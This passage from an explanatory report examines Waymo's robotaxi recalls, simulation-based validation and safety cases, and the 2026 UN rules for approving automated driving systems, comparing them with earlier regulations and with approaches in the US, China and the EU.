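Waymo's filings contain few details of how it validated the fixes. The company called the pole update "fully-validated" and reported "successful validation" of the school bus update, but did not describe the tests. It wrote that the update for gates and chains had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of collisions, without giving a figure. For the construction zones, it listed the changes but mentioned no validation.

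Later driving casts doubt on two of the remedies. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five illegal passes of school buses after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district describing one violation, in which a car passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on nearly 3,000 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

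The freeway problem also returned in April 2026, when six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

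*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

Nine days of driving was probably too short to show that the first remedy worked. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about three times the former average distance between incidents, driven without an incident. The incidents also came in clusters, because many cars can meet the same road closure in one night, so a period without incidents may mean only that no difficult closure was on a busy route.

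### What the averages show about perception

The recalls do not refute Waymo's crash statistics, because most of the incidents injured nobody and the comparison covers only surface streets, which excludes the driving that led to the freeway ban.

Like Tesla's figures for FSD, Waymo's average crash rate can hide a high risk in rare situations. Suppose work zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and its cars had serious injury crashes there at ten times the human rate. The expected number of such crashes would be only about 0.6, with a 57% chance of none.

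Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology, citing a RAND model in which earlier deployment prevented more harm overall. This is a good argument for allowing a robotaxi service that prevents injuries, but a poor one for leaving a known weakness in place, because a company can fix the weakness or avoid the situations that expose it while the service continues.

The record is more informative about perception in common situations. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93. Waymo's cars could hardly have had so few on busy city streets if they often failed to detect people in time. But the figure doesn't measure how often the detector misses someone, because many misses cause no harm.

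Other makers cannot rely on Waymo's record either, because it covers cars that combine cameras, lidar and radar, use detailed maps and can ask remote staff for help. It provides little evidence about a system that uses cameras alone.

Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. An automated car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, so the smaller reduction may have little to do with perception. Waymo's breakdown does not show which vehicle struck the other.

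### Replaying old miles with new software

Simulation lets engineers test a new software release on miles already driven. In the simplest form, called replay, they feed the new software sensor data from earlier drives and compare its detections with what was actually there. If one scene worth replaying occurs every 1,000 miles (a rate made up for illustration), Waymo's driverless miles would contain about 271,000 of them. 1,000 computers, each replaying one scene per minute, could replay them all in under five hours.

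Replay suits perception testing because the detector's output does not change the recording. It is less suitable for testing how the car drives. If the new release brakes earlier than the old one, the car is no longer where its sensors recorded the scene, and a recorded cyclist cannot react to it. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation, which calculates what the sensors would register from the new position and how other people would respond. The results depend on how the simulation models the sensors and other people. For instance, if the simulated driver behind always brakes in time, the simulation will never show a sudden stop causing a rear-end collision.

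Waymo has simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The perfect score is partly due to the software not drinking or speeding, so the 82% is better evidence of its ability to avoid a crash. Simulating crashes caused by people cannot test for mistakes that only the software would make, such as driving on because it has classified the car as blocking a school bus.

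Waymo also compares its software in conflict scenarios with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. It made a similar comparison after a crash in January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car slowed from 17 to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, and Waymo says an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy. But the comparison is less favourable to Waymo if a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

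Engineers need evidence that a simulator matches real driving before they rely on its results. They can take a recorded drive, run the software version that was in the car at the time, and check that the simulated car brakes at the same moment and stops in the same place as the real car did. They can also recreate a test track in the simulator and compare stopping distances with those measured on the real track. To check simulated camera images, they can compare the detector's miss rates on real and simulated versions of the same scene, separately for each distance and type of weather. Good average agreement can hide failures in particular conditions. If a simulator reproduces 98 of 100 drives and both failures were on wet roads at night, engineers shouldn't rely on it for those conditions.

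The hardest test of the simulator is to predict how many minor collisions a new release will have per million miles before it goes on the road. Engineers can then compare the prediction with the actual rate in the first weeks of driving. A good match supports the simulator's other results, though it cannot confirm a predicted rate of deaths.

Simulations also find only the problems that engineers check for. If the August 2025 release had driven past a stopped school bus in simulation without hitting anyone, a test that counted only collisions would have recorded a success. The test would have needed a separate check to catch the problem, one that confirmed the car stayed stopped until the bus switched off its red lights.

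### How Waymo's safety case combines the evidence

Waymo's safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before deployment. The criteria cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Waymo uses a process called the Safety Framework to decide whether each software release is ready, and uses the safety case to examine whether that process is adequate.

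Waymo uses the crash record to check the process after deployment, and does not claim that it proves a new release safe. This is sensible because crash statistics, although they come from real streets, arrive late and mostly describe older software. Simulation can test a release before it is used on public roads, but the results depend on models. Field monitoring can reveal problems that are missing from both, as it did with the school buses. An internal Field Safety Committee reviews such events and can restrict driving, and a Safety Board decides on recalls.

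Waymo's public description explains the process but gives neither the values of the acceptance criteria nor the results for any release. Outsiders therefore cannot look for weak steps in the argument the way they could with SMIRK. They can judge it mainly by the crash record and by how the company handles failures.

Waymo argues that good results also build confidence that the process will work in new areas. This is reasonable for another city with similar streets, but less so for freeways, where speeds are higher and road closures look different. Waymo used this process to return its cars to freeways in June, and by November they were driving into closed lanes again. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers a similar problem that insurers have when they set prices for a new type of driving.

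California's regulator imposed its ban partly because the incidents recurred after Waymo took corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the regulator that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

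## Approval by safety case: the 2026 UN rules on automated driving

Outsiders cannot properly check Waymo's safety case. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that make government authorities responsible for checking such arguments. In countries with type approval, the maker of an automated driving system (ADS) will have to argue that the system is acceptably safe, and an authority will judge the argument before the cars go on sale. The rules set no maximum rate of missed pedestrians and no minimum detection distance, so approval depends heavily on who judges the argument.

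### Two texts and their legal force

WP.29, the forum that adopted the rules, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the United States, China and Japan also take part. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. WP.29 adopted two parallel texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

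Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected this to take about a month, which contradicts the UN notice. The regulation will not bind a party that objects, or one that accepts the text but gives notice that it will not apply it yet. The European Union, Britain and Japan all backed the rules and belong to the 1958 agreement, so they will probably apply Regulation 185, but the list of parties applying it will not be final until after the deadline.

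GTR 26 does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to bring some or all of the text into its own law, and must explain why in writing if it finds that it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

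Both texts apply only to systems that do the whole driving task while engaged. They would cover a Waymo taxi or a motorway system that lets the driver read, but not Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) or Smart Summon.

### An audit of the company

The maker must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars are taken out of service. According to Sidley, the draft GTR includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. Draft guidance on the rules covers the company's safety policy, organisational structure, training plans and channels for staff to report problems.

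Several of the earlier failures were of this kind. Uber set up a safety department independent of its developers only after the Tempe crash, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum. An auditor could have found both weaknesses without understanding neural networks. But good procedures are only indirect evidence that a detector works. The SMIRK team followed a careful method and still produced software that rejected a construction worker.

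### The argument and the tests

The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, much like the one for SMIRK, but it covers the whole driving system. It has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer describes that domain by its roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic, and supports the argument with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads.

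Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a scene, but only track and road tests can show whether its results match a real car's behaviour. The maker must therefore show that its simulator is credible and state the simulator's limits. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the database of vehicle rules, suggests judging test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because no single one is enough. It also calls for testing with a realistic range of users, not only engineers.

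The authority can then run its own "confirmatory" tests. According to a European Commission proposal for the guidance, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. This is useful because the maker can't train its network on scenes it doesn't know in advance. But as with track tests of emergency braking, a few runs can't measure a low failure rate. A system that fails in 5% of the situations an assessor might choose has a 36% chance of passing 20 chosen at random.

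The assessor will learn more by testing the weakest assumption in the safety case. For example, if the maker claims that the car recognises people in any clothing, one run with a pedestrian in reflective strips could disprove the claim.

SAE International proposed guidance for collisions during the maker's road tests or the confirmatory tests. The maker would have to analyse the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. This would have been a better rule for SMIRK, whose testers counted two simulated collisions as passes because the car had started to brake.

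### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than the average in Waymo's crash statistics, which includes drunk drivers, but it is harder to measure because nobody collects crash rates for careful drivers alone.

A British proposal of May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have makers explain how they apply the concept. It allows approaches based on a reference driver or on behaviour. For the first, engineers presumably model a person's reaction time and braking, and check that the ADS does at least as well in the same emergency. For the second, they would list what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked cars near a school, and check that the ADS does it too. The results can differ,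 as in Waymo's Santa Monica crash, where a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly.

The result also depends on which reference driver the maker chooses. Suppose one maker's model driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds and another's after two seconds, and both then brake at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the first driver stops in about 30 metres and the second in about 42. An ADS that needs 35 metres would be worse than a careful driver under the first maker's model but better under the second's.

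Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, made a similar objection to the draft GTR. It accepts the comparison with a human driver as a general idea but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check.

"Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold either. American law uses the same phrase to define a safety defect, and NHTSA's decisions show how much judgement it takes to apply. The agency closed its Summon investigation after 97 crashes without injury, but Hyundai recalled cars for early emergency braking after four.

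### What the rules ask of perception

The draft GTR's main requirement for perception, as Sidley quotes it, is that the system "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for the driving task. The draft does not prescribe any sensor, so a maker could seek approval for a system that uses only cameras.

The assessor can still derive numbers from the ODD. A system that drives at up to 130 km/h needs 111 metres to stop for an object in its lane, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². One limited to 60 km/h needs only 28 metres. The assessor can ask the maker of the faster system for evidence that its detector finds a stopped car or a fallen load at 111 metres in the heaviest rain the ODD allows. A single detection distance fixed in the rules would be too short for the faster system or longer than the slower one needs.

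An acceptable miss rate is much harder to derive. The assessor has to estimate how often such objects appear, how often a miss leads to a collision and how much harm is reasonable. None of these has a prescribed value, so two competent assessors could reach limits that differ by a factor of ten.

The guidance covers some objects in more detail. Under a British proposal, the ADS needs strategies for instructions from police officers and other road safety agents, which may come through lights, sirens, written signs or recorded messages. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff for this or let the officer drive the car. These strategies could be tested on cases like that of the Waymo that moved off after an officer had stopped it.

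The rules also cover animals. One annex lists animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working party put off the decision.

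For systems that can hand control back to a person, the rules also rely on perception inside the car to judge whether the user is ready to drive. One criterion is that the user is looking at a relevant area. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the user must also be in a position to reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. In the Ford crash in Philadelphia, a phone was apparently in the driver's line of sight, which shows why checking gaze is not enough.

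### Learned components and updates

Neither text contains a separate test for neural networks. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of another UN document, on artificial intelligence, regulated safety systems in cars do not learn while customers are driving them. Retraining creates a new version, which the maker has to validate, submit for assessment and distribute under the UN rules for software updates. In principle, this requires fresh evidence for changes such as Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

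Frequent reassessment by a regulator takes time and could delay a fix for a dangerous fault. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of its stated advantages is that it avoids a new approval for each model update. That may be sensible for small changes, but a retrained network has no reliable boundary between small and large changes. An authority that gives up re-approval would at least need the maker to rerun a fixed set of safety tests and report anything that got worse.

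End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions, are harder to assess. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after an accident. It proposed identifying the issues and discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before amending the rules. Without a log of object classes and predicted paths like the one the NTSB used in the Tempe investigation, the safety case would have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

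### Reports after approval

The maker must monitor its cars after approval and report safety problems to the authority. Consumer Reports says the draft calls for prompt notifications of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on wider trends. Each car also needs a data recorder for automated driving, which the authority can use to reconstruct events.

The definition of a problem is still partly open. SAE International proposed that weak performance should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. A maker could therefore call the severity low, but an authority could reasonably judge it by what would happen if a child stepped out from behind the bus.

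Makers could also monitor near misses, which are more common than crashes. The European Commission presented research on such indicators using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by following distance than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The figure for time to collision was 0.832. These indicators are useful for spotting trends, but an ADS usually calculates these distances from its own perception. If it misses a pedestrian and passes half a metre from her, it may not record a near miss.

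### The earlier rules: lane keeping and driver assistance

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, shows what a more prescriptive approach looks like. It covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. For some emergencies, it states exactly when the car must avoid a collision. If a slower vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

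v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking and 0.35 seconds is the delay. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The car must therefore avoid a collision if the gap is 15 metres, but is not required to if it is 5 metres. The requirement also applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the software has about 1.1 seconds to recognise the cut-in and start braking.

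Regulation 157 also provides a model of a competent human driver as guidance. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 seconds. Engineers can use this model to calculate whether the driver would have crashed when another vehicle cut in, but they can't do the same for a police officer's hand signal or a flooded road, both of which robotaxis encounter.

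| Rule | Systems | Main basis for approval |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | Set performance limits and tests, with an audit of the maker's documents |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Tests, an audit and requirements for monitoring the driver |
| UN Regulation 185 | Any ADS (Levels 3 to 5) | Safety management system, safety case and reports from service |

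Regulations 157 and 185 differ in emphasis. Both require the manufacturer to document its safety analysis, and both involve tests. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The driver stays responsible, so the maker has to show both that the car drives acceptably and that it keeps the driver engaged. A proposed amendment would vary the type and position of test targets, including stationary ones, and require makers to prove at least every three years that their safety management system still complies. The amendment seems to concern Regulation 171, though the GlobalAutoRegs summary does not name the regulation.

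### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla sought European approval for its supervised FSD through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. FSD is a Level 2 system, so Regulation 185 would not have applied even if it had been in force. Tesla planned to show that part of the system complied with Regulation 171 and to seek exemptions for the rest, such as changing lanes with the driver's hands off the wheel and assistance away from motorways.

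Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law provides these exemptions for technology that existing rules do not allow. The maker must explain why its technology conflicts with the rules, describe the effect on safety, and present test results showing that the car is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other member states accept it. The European Commission decides whether the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

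This process already bases approval on an argument, though without the full structure of a safety case. Checking that a headlamp is "at least as safe" is simple, but no existing rule limits how often a supervised car may misread a junction. The authority has to decide what to compare the system with and whether to count the driver as part of the system. For Level 2 it must count the driver, so the evidence has to include how well ordinary owners supervise after months of use. Track tests with professional drivers can't show this.

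In November 2025, Tesla announced that the RDW had committed to a national approval in February 2026. The RDW replied that it expected Tesla to demonstrate the system in February, and that it remained to be seen whether the schedule would hold. Tesla's claim of a low crash rate over 100 million kilometres in Europe suggests that drivers there were using the system on a large scale by 2026. But an overall crash rate does not show whether each exempted behaviour is as safe as following the rule it replaces. To judge that, the RDW would need separate results for hands-off lane changes, city junctions and poor visibility.

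### The United States, China and the EU's AI Act

American safety standards must be objective, so a safety case would be hard to adopt as a binding standard. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, work zones and remote assistance. The comment period will stay open until at least 31 July 2027. NHTSA is also removing rules that make little sense without a driver. One proposal would exempt vehicles without manual controls from displaying the selected gear (NHTSA).

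Manufacturers already have to file crash reports, and Consumer Reports wants these to include the distance driven with the system engaged. It also wants independent experts to examine any safety case so that it doesn't become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the separate state rules with a federal framework. If states could no longer act and the federal regulator was slower, restrictions like California's freeway ban on Waymo would come later.

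China is writing its own, more detailed rules. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation on automated driving builds on the draft GTR but adds provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For Level 2 systems, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025, which is planned to apply to new models from 2027. The draft combines track tests, road tests and a document review, and requires cars to monitor whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The United States has no comparable standard for Level 2 systems.

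The EU's AI Act applies to cars mostly indirectly, through vehicle law. The Act classes AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products as high-risk, and sets requirements for such systems on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. But it exempts vehicles covered by the type-approval laws from most of its direct obligations. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector, and the Act's requirements on training data will affect the detector only if vehicle law includes them.

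The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which predate Regulation 185. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they combine performance tests with documents from the maker showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The 2026 amendment on automated valet parking is part of the same framework.

### Argument against test

The best reason to judge a safety case is that a list of tests can't cover everything an ADS will meet. In Waymo's recalls, the cars hit a towed pickup, drove into flood water and passed school buses. A regulator could add a test for each, but a safety case requires the company to look for such situations beforehand and explain why its search was thorough enough. A safety case can also fit systems as different as a motorway pilot and a city taxi. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules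 for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the rules as neutral about technology and use, and expects them to prevent fragmented national approaches.

But a flawed argument can look complete, and finding the flaw takes skill. A proposal for a UN working group on AI acknowledged that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how makers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*). The text of the rules also makes assessment harder. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The guidance document should help, but its drafters plan for WP.29 to adopt it in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Final proposals for the next round of amendments are due by January 2029.

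Mutual recognition makes differences in skill between approval authorities more serious. Suppose four authorities would each spot a certain dangerous flaw nine times in ten, and a fifth only half the time. A maker that applies to the fifth has an even chance of getting the flawed system approved, and the other four would normally have to accept the result. This can happen even if the maker isn't looking for a lenient authority, since it may simply apply where it has an office.

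Countries that receive an approval from abroad could act as a check if they examined the evidence themselves. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to receiving authorities, and Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. For Regulation 157, negotiators have discussed giving receiving authorities at least 30 days' notice before an approval that covers their territory, with time for review and a way to settle disputes. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations opposed mandatory notice but were willing to share documents during the process (GlobalAutoRegs). Thirty days is a short time to review a safety case that took years to write, but it would be enough to ask about one doubtful claim.

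Confidentiality weakens the outside check further. An authority can demand data that Tesla or Waymo would never publish, which improves on a voluntary safety case, but only a few officials will see it. Britain has also raised the possibility of approving a supplier's ADS separately from any particular car, and lists withheld information among the risks. The carmaker might then install a system without knowing where its detector is weak.

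Fixed tests have strengths that safety cases lack. Anyone can repeat them, a failure is hard to explain away, and they set the same minimum everywhere. They would work best as a basic requirement alongside the safety case. An authority could, for instance, require every city ADS to stop for a child at night, and rely on the maker's safety case for the thousands of situations that no test covers. With each approval, it could also publish detection rates by distance, light and type of road user without revealing any source code.
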